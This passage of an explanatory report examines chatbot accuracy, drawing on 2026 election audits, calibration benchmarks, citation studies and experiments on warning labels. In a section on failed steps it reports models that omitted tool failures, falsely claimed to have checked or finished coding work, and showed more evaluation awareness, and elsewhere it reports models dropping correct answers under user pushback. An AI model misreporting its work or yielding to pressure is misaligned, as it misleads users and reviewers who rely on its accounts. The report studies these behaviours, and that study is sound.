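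Established tests are technically easy to convert. He and colleagues ran GPQA and MMLU-Pro with stated thresholds, which required only a new instruction and scoring formula. But these were research experiments, and developers will have little reason to respond until the leaderboards they compete on rank models by such scores.

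## How well do test results predict errors in everyday use?

A test score would predict everyday errors if people asked a chatbot the same mix of questions as the test contains, in the same way. If w is the share of questions of a given kind and e is the chatbot's error rate on that kind, then

overall error rate = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + w₃e₃ + …

The share of questions about recently changed facts differs between tests and everyday use. Suppose a chatbot gets 2% of settled facts wrong and 15% of facts that changed recently. If only 2% of a test's questions are about recent changes, the measured error rate will be about 2.3%. If half of a voter's questions are about deadlines and ID rules that have just changed, and the rest are about settled facts, the voter will get wrong answers 8.5% of the time.

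A test can also produce a higher error rate than everyday use because of how its questions were chosen. OpenAI, for example, built a test from conversations in which earlier models had made mistakes.

Artificial Analysis found almost no difference between scores on its public and private questions. This eases the well-known worry about leaked questions for that test, but it is weak evidence about older tests whose questions have all been public for years.

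Researchers find other gaps when they audit released products by asking them questions and checking the answers. The US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 prompted several such audits.

### Facts that change

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study for the non-profit research group Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), examined 2,400 chatbot answers collected in June 2026. The researchers put 20 questions about each of ten states to the free default models of six companies, once in English and once in Spanish, with web search switched on. Fifteen were ordinary voter questions, and five were leading questions built on false or disputed claims. The researchers first used official sources to write full reference answers to the ordinary questions. A language model then identified possible faults in each chatbot's answer, and seven analysts made the final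 judgement.

Of the 900 English answers to ordinary questions, 71% were accurate and complete, 16% were incomplete or unclear, 6% were outdated and 6% were inaccurate. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave outdated information in 20% of its English answers, some of it from the 2024 election, so web search does not guarantee a current answer.

ISD counts only the outdated and inaccurate answers, 12% in total, as able to meaningfully mislead voters. This figure is probably too low, because ISD's coding rules define an incomplete answer as one that could leave a voter with a rejected ballot or a missed deadline. The share of answers that could cause someone to lose their vote is therefore between 12% and 29%.

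Lists of candidates change even faster than voting rules. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) reports that ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers about races for governor in early 2026. States United, a non-profit, calls this a structural limitation, because chatbots retrieve information only periodically. Its data also suggest a fault that developers could fix. ChatGPT's answers about these races contained more than five links to Wikipedia on average, while answers about candidates almost never linked directly to a state election site.

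Full Fact found similar weaknesses outside elections. Its staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and scored the answers for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. For the first report, they hand-marked repeated answers to 22 questions on subjects ranging from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main falsehood behind any of the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes presented old policies or figures as current, and several presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied throughout it.

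Repeating the same questions daily can show whether a chatbot's errors persist, which a single round can't. If a chatbot gives wrong answers 10% of the time, it may be wrong about every question one day in ten, or about one question in ten every day. In the second case, everyone who asks that question is misinformed, even if they ask again the next day. ISD asked each question once, so its figures can't distinguish between the two cases. Full Fact found clear inconsistency in only a handful of cases, including one model that stopped giving a coherent answer.

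### Other languages

Every model in the ISD study did worse in Spanish:

| Model | Accurate and complete in English | Change in Spanish (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | −7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | more than −20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | −10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | −14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64% | −24 |
| Muse Spark | 61% | −23 |

Each English figure is based on 150 answers, so GPT-5.5's five-point lead over Gemini could be due to chance. In Spanish, GPT-5.5's lead is much larger. A Spanish speaker who used the English scores to choose between the two models would have missed the main difference between them.

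Many of the weaker Spanish answers had the right core information but lacked the exceptions or details a voter would need to act on it. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that a larger audit by the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) also found significant gaps between English and Spanish. The audit covered 151,872 answers from seven AI products about 63 races.

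UNESCO and University College London tested up to 33 models on climate questions in 13 languages. Average accuracy was 88.6% in English and about the same in Spanish, French and Portuguese, according to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026). It fell to 83.6% in Hindi and Bengali, 81.4% in Urdu and 78.3% in Swahili, where the error rate was nearly twice that in English.

The two studies' results are compatible if the language gap depends on the subject. Textbooks and encyclopedias explain the greenhouse effect in both Spanish and English, whereas some details of a state's ballot rules may be easy to find only in English. Neither study tested this explanation, but a developer still can't safely assume that a small gap on general knowledge means a small gap on local rules.

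### Users who push back

Most factual tests end after one answer, but a real user may disagree with it. The UNESCO and UCL researchers took answers that 15 models had got right and challenged them, first with simple disagreement, then with claims of expertise and finally with made-up evidence. Every model backed down on some answers. Under enough pressure, some agreed with falsehoods, such as the claim that something other than carbon dioxide is the main cause of climate change.

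About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first sign of disagreement. EconoTimes' *UNESCO Study Finds AI Models Near Chance on Combined Climate Policies* (2026) puts the loss of accuracy under repeated challenge at 31 to 35 percentage points. If both figures describe the same conversations, simple disagreement overturned roughly a quarter of all answers. A model that scores 90% on a test that asks each question only once could therefore be much less reliable for someone who starts with a misconception and argues for it.

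The researchers challenged only correct answers, so a model that never changed its answers would have had a perfect result, even though it would reject a user's valid corrections. A fuller test would also challenge wrong answers and measure how often the model changes each kind.

A false claim in a single question seems to cause far fewer errors. All six models in the ISD study rejected most of the claims in the leading questions, and none affirmed them more than 4% of the time. De la Fuente and colleagues note that real users are more likely to keep arguing, which could shift the answers toward the users' views.

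Refusals can weaken over several messages too. The broadcaster NPR asked five chatbots whom to vote for in New York, and all five declined at first. After two or three prompts, often including a remark that the user was in a hurry, every chatbot except Gemini gave some of the supposed voters a list of candidates. Recommending a candidate isn't misinformation, but a test that checked only the first reply would have recorded five refusals.

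### The version that people use

Developers and benchmarking companies usually publish results for the strongest models, while many people use whichever model is free. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the highest net score on AA-Omniscience. That month, ISD tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model people without a subscription got, and it came fourth of six in English. These results can both be right because they cover different models and different questions.

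AA-Omniscience tests models without search, and adding search changes the product again. The AI summaries in search results are also a separate product from chatbots, and in NPR's test of foreign propaganda, some of these summaries called for more caution than the chatbots did. States United cites a study for the *New York Times* in which 37 to 56% of answers in Google's AI Overviews, depending on the model, made claims that their cited sources did not support. Such claims may still be true, but readers can't confirm them from those sources.

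Companies also change their products without announcing it. Around 2 February 2026, partway through States United's study, Google's AI began to answer many election questions with only a list of links. Its answers in private browsing sessions had averaged about 225 words, but many now contained just nine words. The written summaries had mentioned an official state election site 55.6% of the time, while the link lists never mentioned one. The summaries came back on some later days and then disappeared again.

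When States United asked Google's AI about the change, the reply mentioned accuracy, fewer hallucinations and making search more profitable. This is weak evidence of Google's reasons, because a chatbot can make up explanations for its own behaviour, just as it can make up references.

Changing which questions a chatbot will answer can change its error rate, even if the model stays the same. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) describes Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude as becoming more willing to answer questions about the midterms. A chatbot can't get a question wrong if it declines to answer, so one that starts answering will give more wrong answers and more useful ones.

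### Why the published rates can't be compared

IFPG's audit found that 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises NPR's coverage. In 5.9% of answers, the error could mislead a voter, for example about a deadline or the day of the election.

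The products included in this average differed widely. Claude gave wrong or outdated information about voting one time in three, Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. If all seven products answered equally many questions, the other four must have averaged about 7%. ChatGPT is the most widely used chatbot in the United States, so a typical voter's risk was probably closer to one in ten than to one in three.

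Audits of news answers use broader definitions of failure. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assess answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. According to beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content*, 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem, but only 20% had major accuracy problems. Serious sourcing problems were more common, at 31% according to Library Learning Space.

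The gap is wider in a study by the company Forum AI, which asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, while nearly 36% contained a factual error.

| Audit | Answers tested | What counted as a failure | Share |
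|---|---|---|---|
| ISD, de la Fuente and colleagues | Voting questions in English, six free models, June 2026 | Incomplete, outdated or inaccurate | 29% |
| | | Outdated or inaccurate | 12% |
| IFPG, reported by Bot Mutiny | Voting questions, seven products, October 2026 | Outdated or inaccurate | 13.9% |
| | | An error that could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
| States United | Election questions, ChatGPT and Google AI, early 2026 | A verifiable factual error | 0% |
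| Forum AI, reported by Bloomberg | Election questions, four chatbots, published May 2026 | Inaccurate, biased or badly sourced | 90% |
| | | At least one factual error | 36% |
| EBU and BBC, reported by beSpacific | News questions, four assistants, 2025 | Any significant problem | 45% |
| | | A major accuracy problem | 20% |

States United found a 0% error rate in its second round, down from 6.9% for Google AI and 8.2% for ChatGPT in its first, in autumn 2025. Some of the improvement may be real, but the second round covered three states instead of six, and at least 79 of its 402 answers were bare lists of links, which contain no claims that could be wrong. States United also counted an incomplete list of candidates as accurate if everyone on it was a real candidate. ISD and IFPG later found faults in about one in ten of ChatGPT's answers, using other questions and stricter or different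 rules.

Measured error rates depend as much on which questions are asked as on how errors are defined. ISD deliberately chose states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or past controversies, and it warns against reading its figures as national averages. Lepper (2026) reports that the think tank Demos tested AI tools on a single day before the 2026 Scottish election and found factual errors in more than a third of the answers. Some answers gave the wrong date for the election.

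The same is true of tests with false claims. In January 2026, 11 chatbots repeated false claims from the news more than 28% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). Five months later, ISD found that no model did so more than 4% of the time. Chatbots may have improved in between, but the tests also differed. NewsGuard used only ten claims, all spreading online at the time, and included several products that ISD left out. ISD's claims concerned recurring controversies that fact-checkers and officials have had time to answer.

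Headlines can also combine different kinds of failure. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reports an error rate of nearly 48% from a *Washington Post* review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides. That figure is the share of cases in which a chatbot failed to find the congressional district for an address. When chatbots did name a district, they were wrong 22% of the time, or in about 11% of all cases. A voter who gets no district can look it up, but one who gets the wrong district may prepare for a race that isn't on their ballot.

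Finally, the figures go out of date. Gemini was by far the worst assistant in the EBU and BBC study, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. Less than a year later, a newer Gemini model came second in ISD's English results. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but a third round does not seem to have appeared yet. The 45% figure describes products that have since changed several times.

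For the same reasons, readers can't use any of these rates to confirm or refute the error rates a developer reports. For example, a voter's question about a registration deadline is unlike both OpenAI's flagged conversations and the obscure facts in Anthropic's test.

### What the companies object to

Anthropic's main objection is that IFPG put some of its questions to Claude through an API, the channel software developers use, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The objection is reasonable in principle. ISD, which used APIs for five of its six models, lists the same limitation, since the apps may add instructions and filters that the API lacks. IFPG replied that it had compared Claude's answers through the API and on the web and found them similar. That comparison was internal, so publishing the paired answers would help settle the matter.

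Testing the app wouldn't necessarily show higher accuracy. ISD questioned Muse Spark by hand in Meta's own chatbot, and the model had the lowest accuracy in both languages. But Muse Spark is another company's model, so its result can't show how Claude would have done.

OpenAI objected that NPR's attempts to get voting recommendations didn't represent how most voters use ChatGPT, because NPR was trying to elicit a particular response. The objection is fair about how often people make such requests. Anthropic likewise found that requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01% of US Claude conversations in one week of September. But neither point affects IFPG's 13.9% figure, which comes from ordinary questions about how to vote.

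The harm from such errors also depends on how many people they reach. Wilkins cites a Pew survey from late October in which 8% of US voters had used a chatbot to look up election information. That limits the total harm in 2026, but it doesn't reduce the error rate for those voters.

### What a test result can change

A developer can respond to a bad result by delaying a release or training the model further on the kinds of question it gets wrong. Test results can also help buyers. A county election office choosing a chatbot for Spanish-speaking residents would learn more from ISD's Spanish results than from any leaderboard, and still more from testing each product on questions from its own residents. With 300 such questions, it could estimate an error rate of about 10% to within three or four percentage points. It would have to repeat the test occasionally, because the company could change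 the product without telling customers.

In the election case, the companies described changes to products that were already in use. Anthropic updated the default instructions in its Claude app to improve its replies to requests for voting advice, and Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced on 20 October that ChatGPT now drew on data from Democracy Works, an organisation that compiles registration rules, deadlines and voting locations with state and local officials. This directly addresses the outdated answers by giving the model a current source to use instead of its memory or whatever a search turns up. The timing doesn't prove that the audits caused any of these changes, and only repeating the same questions could show how many errors they prevented.

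The changes also could not correct answers that chatbots had already given. By 20 October, voter registration had closed in Texas, one of the states ISD had tested in June. A Texan who had relied on a wrong deadline in September could no longer register in time for the election.

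## Can a model tell readers how far to trust a particular answer?

A Texan who got a wrong registration deadline from a chatbot in September could have checked it with the county if something in the answer had suggested doing so. A chatbot can mark a doubtful answer by stating its confidence as a percentage, hedging in words, linking to a source or reporting that a step such as a web search failed. These signs help only if they are accurate and readers act on them sensibly.

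### Scoring a stated confidence

A calibrated model is right about 90% of the time when it states 90% confidence. A model that is right only 70% of the time at that confidence level is overconfident.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, measures how closely a model's stated confidence matches whether its answers are right. Each answer's penalty is the squared difference between the stated confidence, a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model's score is the average penalty over all its answers, and lower is better.

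| Stated confidence | Cost if right | Cost if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 |

Accuracy scoring rewards a model for guessing, but the Brier score gives it no reason to exaggerate. If the real chance of being right is q, the expected cost of stating p is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is zero only when p equals q, so the average penalty is lowest when the model states its true chance of being right. A model that is right 60% of the time receives an average penalty of 0.24 per answer if it states 60% and 0.33 if it states 90%.

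The second term does not depend on the confidence the model states. It is largest when q is 0.5, so a model whose stated confidence is exactly right still scores badly on questions it has an even chance of answering correctly. The Brier score therefore measures both calibration and knowledge. Calibration alone can also be useless to a reader. A chatbot that gets half its answers right and attaches "50%" to every one is perfectly calibrated, but the figure doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check.

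### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, used the Brier score to test 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The test has 200 private multiple-choice questions, 50 of each of four kinds. Some require the model to picture a physical scene, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. Others are multi-step calculations, or ask for a particular word in a well-known book. The last kind is practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model chose one of four options and gave a probability from 0 to 100, and it went through the whole set three times.

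Someone who guesses at random and states 25% confidence each time would score 0.1875. Five of the 15 models scored worse. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, which is what a model would score if it were always certain and wrong 37% of the time. Nearly all of Flash-Lite's stated probabilities were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%.

The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, got 82.7% of the questions right. ffrench-Constant and colleagues emphasise that a different model, Claude Opus 4.6, was the best calibrated, with the lowest Brier score. But both models' scores round to 0.103, so this comparison is weak evidence that accuracy and calibration differ. Claude Opus 4.6 was also biased towards underconfidence, as its stated confidence was below its accuracy on all four kinds of question.

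The human result is better evidence. One volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, got only 70.5% right but scored 0.105, almost level with the two leading models. If the volunteer had stated 70.5% confidence every time, the score would have been 0.208, so varying it halved the penalty. The same calculation for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gives 0.143, and its actual score was only 28% lower. The volunteer seems to have been better at separating right answers from wrong ones, though one person is a very small sample.

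GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but was 0.121 at high effort. The results for OpenAI's models and the Gemini 2.5 models partly reflect copyright policy instead of calibration, because these models sometimes declined to reproduce a word from a book, and the researchers scored each refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence.

Software can use these percentages, for instance by sending every answer below 70% to a human reviewer. The test shows that the best models of early 2026 gave percentages reliable enough for such a rule on questions like these, but some models on sale at the same time did not. An organisation would have to test its own model on its own questions. In ordinary conversations, chatbots seldom give a percentage unless the user asks.

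### From percentages to words

When a chatbot does express doubt, it usually does so with phrases such as "probably" or "I'm not sure". *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) proposes a way to measure whether such phrases match the model's own uncertainty:

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

The average covers the claims in an answer. Decisiveness is how certain the wording sounds, from 0 to 1, and confidence is how consistently the model gives the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly.

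In the earlier example, seven of ten answers gave 1948 as the birth year of Ingrid Solberg, the invented glaciologist, so the model's confidence in that year is 0.7. The flat statement "Solberg was born in 1948" has a decisiveness of 1 and a faithfulness of 0.7. If readers take "probably" to mean about 70%, "Solberg was probably born in 1948" has a faithfulness of 1. Too much hedging also lowers faithfulness. The models of 2024 scored poorly on this measure, mostly because they answered decisively even when their confidence was low.

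*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that chatbots rarely expressed doubt, even when they were wrong. When prompts told them to express their confidence, an average of 47% of their confident answers were wrong. Post-training may be part of the cause, because people who compare answers for training data tend to rate those that express uncertainty lower. Training on these preferences teaches the model to sound sure, regardless of what benchmarks reward.

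These measurements are more than two years old. ConfidenceBench suggests that the best models can now give a reasonable confidence estimate on request, but it did not test whether the wording of their ordinary answers matches that estimate. Full Fact titled the first report on its 2026 benchmark "Why AI chatbots have a confidence problem". The benchmark counts communicating uncertainty and acknowledging limitations as part of transparency, along with citing good sources and separating fact from opinion.

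Even if a model chooses its words carefully, readers may take them differently. In one experiment, *Relying on the Unreliable* measured how often people chose to rely on an answer, depending on the phrase that introduced it:

| Opening phrase | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not 100% sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I would say it's" | 52% |
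| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm quite sure it's" | 92% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The figures move in steps of four points, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences mean little. The large differences are a problem for anyone who wants a model to express its confidence in words. "Pretty sure" and "quite sure" mean almost the same thing, yet one persuaded half the readers and the other nearly all of them. Someone who is 95% confident can truthfully write "I'm not 100% sure", but if "maybe" follows, almost all readers would discard an answer that is very likely right.

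### What readers do with expressed doubt

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) compares models' internal confidence in their answers with the confidence of people who read those answers. It looks for a calibration gap, the difference between how confident people and models are in the answers, and a discrimination gap, the difference in how well their confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

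People overestimated how often answers were right when they read the explanations that models write by default. Longer explanations made them more confident still, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. This is a problem because longer answers have more room for errors. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, both gaps between people's confidence and the answers' accuracy narrowed.

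This shows that people can take in uncertainty if the text conveys it. But the remedy depends on the model's internal confidence, so readers get no warning of an error the model makes consistently. The study also measured what people believed about the answers, not whether they made better decisions.

In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people medical questions, some with answers from a fictional AI search engine. When those answers expressed doubt in the first person ("I'm not sure, but..."), people agreed with the system less often and got more of the questions right. An exploratory analysis traced the improvement to people accepting fewer wrong answers, although they still accepted some. Impersonal doubt ("It's not clear, but...") had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. The first-person version may work better because readers take it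 as doubt about that particular answer, whereas they could take the impersonal version to mean that the medical question is unsettled.

Relying less on a chatbot does not always lead to more correct decisions. Suppose the answers that a chatbot hedges are right 40% of the time. A reader who rejects one and picks at random from four options will be right only 25% of the time, and would do better to accept it. A reader who looks the question up and finds the right answer 90% of the time gains 50 percentage points. If r is the reader's chance of being right without the chatbot and q is the chance that the hedged answer is right, rejecting the answer changes the reader's accuracy by r − q. A hedge is therefore most useful to readers who can check the answer elsewhere, and may harm those who can't. It can also do harm by making readers doubt true statements. In one of the experiments by He and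 colleagues, a chatbot's "unverifiable" verdict lowered trust in true headlines.

Some designs mark doubtful words instead of whole answers. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested two versions with 30 programmers using AI-written code. Highlighting words the model had given a low probability was no better than highlighting nothing. Programmers worked faster and made more targeted edits when the highlights marked words that a separate model predicted they would need to change. A word can have a low probability because there were several good ways to write the line, so highlighting based on probability alone may direct readers to parts that need no attention.

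### Do the links exist, and do they support the claim?

A source link lets readers judge the evidence for themselves without relying on the model's estimate of its own accuracy, provided that the page exists, supports the claim and is correct.

Some links that AI search tools give don't lead to a working page. Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar (2025), in *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, a study for Columbia University's Tow Center, gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked them to identify each article and link to it. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. For Grok 3, 154 of 200 links led to error pages.

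In the same test, ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles but signalled a lack of confidence in only 15 responses. Even if all 15 were wrong, its wording warned readers about only 11% of its errors. These rates are weak evidence about today's chatbots, because tracing an excerpt is harder than finding a source for an ordinary fact and companies have since replaced all the products tested.

A working link may lead to a page that doesn't support the answer. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, examined four early AI search engines. On average, 51.5% of sentences were fully supported by their citations (citation recall), and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they accompanied (citation precision). Answers that people found more fluent and useful tended to have worse citations. One likely reason is that an answer that stays close to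 its sources is easy to support but may not address the question directly.

In a 2025 study in *Nature Communications*, Wu and colleagues checked the references that models gave for medical answers. When GPT-4o used web search, about 30% of its individual statements lacked support from the cited sources, and nearly half its responses were not fully supported. Many answers in Google's AI Overviews had the same fault. These studies used different products and rules, so their figures don't form a trend, but they do show that a link isn't proof that someone has compared the claim with the page.

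Full Fact found that chatbots were also inconsistent in how openly they attributed claims. A missing link at least shows readers that a claim needs checking, whereas a link that doesn't support the claim can hide that need.

### Do readers open them?

Pew Research Center (2025) tracked the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. When a Google results page included an AI summary, people clicked a link inside the summary on 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

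Suppose 1,000 people each see a summary, and 400 of the summaries contain an unsupported claim. If people click at Pew's rate whether or not the summary is sound, about four of those 400 readers will open a source. Some of the four will open a page about a different part of the answer. People may well click more often when the question matters to them, such as one about a medicine or a voting deadline, but Pew's average covers every kind of search.

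Links also affect readers who don't open them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) found that people trusted answers more when they included citations, even random ones. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people answer factual questions with an AI system's help. Explanations made people rely more on the system whether it was right or wrong, much like the effect of length that Steyvers and colleagues found. People relied less on its wrong answers when it also provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

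These results are compatible if sources help people who open them but only reassure the rest. People answering a question in an experiment have more reason to open a link than people glancing at a search page. Products could make checking easier by showing the relevant passage next to the claim, so that readers can spot a mismatch without leaving the page.

### Admitting that a step failed

A model that searches the web, opens files or runs programs can fail for reasons unrelated to its knowledge. If a search tool returns an error, the model can still write an answer from its training text. A voter who asks about a deadline could then get an answer based on the last election's rules, and it would look just like one based on today's official page.

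In the test with a broken search tool, GPT-5.6 Sol left the problem out of its answers ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also gave both models coding tasks, again at maximum reasoning effort, and looked for false reports about the work, such as claims to have completed an action, checked a result or started a job that was still running in the background. Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra.

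A false claim that something was checked may do more harm than a missing caveat, because it gives a human reviewer a reason not to check it. If a model writes that it has confirmed every reference in a document, a busy reviewer may not look any of them up.

These ratios rank the two models, but a user can't infer from them how often to expect such an omission. A tenfold difference could mean 50% against 5%, or 1% against 0.1%. OpenAI chose the coding tasks because they tend to produce misleading reports, and it expects the rate in everyday use to differ. It also ran both tests without the standard instructions that its products add to discourage this behaviour, so the results describe the underlying model more than ChatGPT.

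According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card of 17 November, the two GPT-6.2 models that followed GPT-6 Astra performed about as well as it did on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes this result in two tests, in which the obstacle could be as simple as a missing file. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

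An instruction is quick to add and needs no retraining, but it helps only in products that include it. A company that builds its own service on the same model would have to write a similar instruction and test whether it works. The test results may also be too favourable. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor did, and Mowshowitz expects evaluations to become more misleading over time. If a model reports obstacles more carefully when it recognises a test, omissions will be more common in real work than in tests.

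Software can alert readers to some failures without relying on the model. The software that runs a web search already records whether the search returned an error, so it can display "search failed" beside the answer. Readers would then know to run the search themselves, even if the model's text didn't mention the problem. This works only for failures that the software can detect. If a search succeeds but returns last year's deadline, the software will record no error.

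## Do general warnings and published limitations protect users?

Most chatbot users see a general warning, which is much simpler than a confidence score or a failed-search message. ChatGPT displays "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." whether the user has asked for the capital of France or an obscure glaciologist's birth year. OpenAI also tells people in its terms of use not to treat the output as their only source of facts, and it describes the models' weaknesses at length in its system cards. These disclosures are easy to provide because they are the same for every answer.

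### What a constant warning can tell a reader

A signal changes the odds that an answer is wrong by a factor that depends on how often it accompanies wrong and right answers:

odds after = odds before × P(signal if wrong) / P(signal if right)

Suppose a chatbot gets 10 of every 100 answers wrong, and it hedges on 6 of the wrong answers and 9 of the right ones. A hedged answer then has a 40% chance of being wrong, so the hedge tells users which answers to check more carefully. A warning that appears under every answer doesn't help them do this, because the chance of error is still 10%.

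A defender of the line can reply that it corrects what people expect before they read any answer. Checking is worthwhile when

chance of error × time lost if wrong > time needed to check

If an error would waste two hours and a check takes five minutes, checking saves time on average when the chance of error is above about 4%. Someone who believes the chatbot is wrong 1% of the time will skip the check, but would check if a warning raised that estimate to 10%.

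The case for general warnings is most convincing for new users. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026). They found that 70% said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% said it never does. A general warning that AI can make mistakes therefore tells most people something they already know. It also leaves out how often AI is wrong and which subjects it handles more reliably, which some respondents wanted to know.

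### Do warnings change what people believe?

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, report one of the better results for warnings. They showed 419 Americans 18 questions with answers written by GPT-3.5. Six answers were right, six contained a subtle fabrication and six a blatant one. About half the participants also saw a notice that the responses "may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". The notice lowered participants' accuracy ratings for the false answers without significantly lowering them for the true ones. It also led participants to click "dislike" more often, but barely affected how often they chose to share an answer.

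The notice appeared with every answer, so participants could not have used it to tell which ones were false. It probably prompted them to use what they already knew. Some of the fabrications were easy to spot that way, such as one that changed the colour white to neon green. Such a warning should help less when the reader has no relevant knowledge.

An experiment on a less familiar subject fits that explanation. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) had people read a misleading ChatGPT article in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. They chose the topic because most people have heard of it but don't know it in detail. ChatGPT's disclaimer, placed after the article, changed neither readers' trust in AI-generated information nor their agreement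 with the article's claims. A longer passage explaining why AI output can be false lowered trust but did not significantly lower agreement.

In a second experiment, telling some readers that fact-checkers had found the article's arguments misleading, and giving them the main criticisms of the theory, did reduce agreement. Each group in these experiments had only about 100 people, so the researchers may have missed a small effect from the disclaimer. But a correction has an advantage over a disclaimer because it identifies what is wrong.

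### Do warnings change what people do?

Changing what people believe doesn't necessarily improve their decisions. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of 18 studies, separates three things a warning might change: whether people suspect an error, whether they check the answer, and whether they rely on it. It concludes that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures reviewed.

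The best evidence in favour of a fixed warning comes from *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), an experiment with 400 people. Participants answered questions from a law school entrance exam, then saw advice from GPT-4o that was wrong half the time, and could change their answers. For one group, each piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it. When the advice differed from their own answer, people made these choices:

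| | No reminder | Reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the advice when it was right | 66% | 71% |
| Kept their own answer when the advice was wrong | 44% | 56% |

The reminder seems to have made people more selective rather than simply more suspicious. But it did not significantly improve their final scores, and it did not make them significantly more selective in a second task, estimating the number of objects in a photograph. The experiment tested three measures on two tasks, so a single favourable result with a p-value of 0.04 could be due to chance.

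In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) found no effect from ChatGPT's warning in a trial with 186 medical students. The students chose between two possible diagnoses in ambiguous cases, then saw advice attributed to ChatGPT that argued for the other diagnosis. They changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time when the warning was displayed and 15.3% of the time when it was not.

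That paper's title overstates its evidence. The students gave the advice little weight even without a warning, so there was little trust to reduce. The confidence interval is also wide enough that the warning could have halved the odds of a change or more than doubled them. Because both diagnoses were plausible, the trial could not show whether a warning stops people from accepting a wrong answer.

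A larger experiment found that a warning can change what people think of a chatbot without clearly reducing its influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted it slightly less than people who saw no banner, but felt about as sure that they had been in the right and were about as willing to make amends. The results don't rule out an improvement of up to about a fifth of a standard deviation. The experiment also tested flattery rather than factual errors, and people may find factual errors easier to discount.

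### Would a more detailed warning work better?

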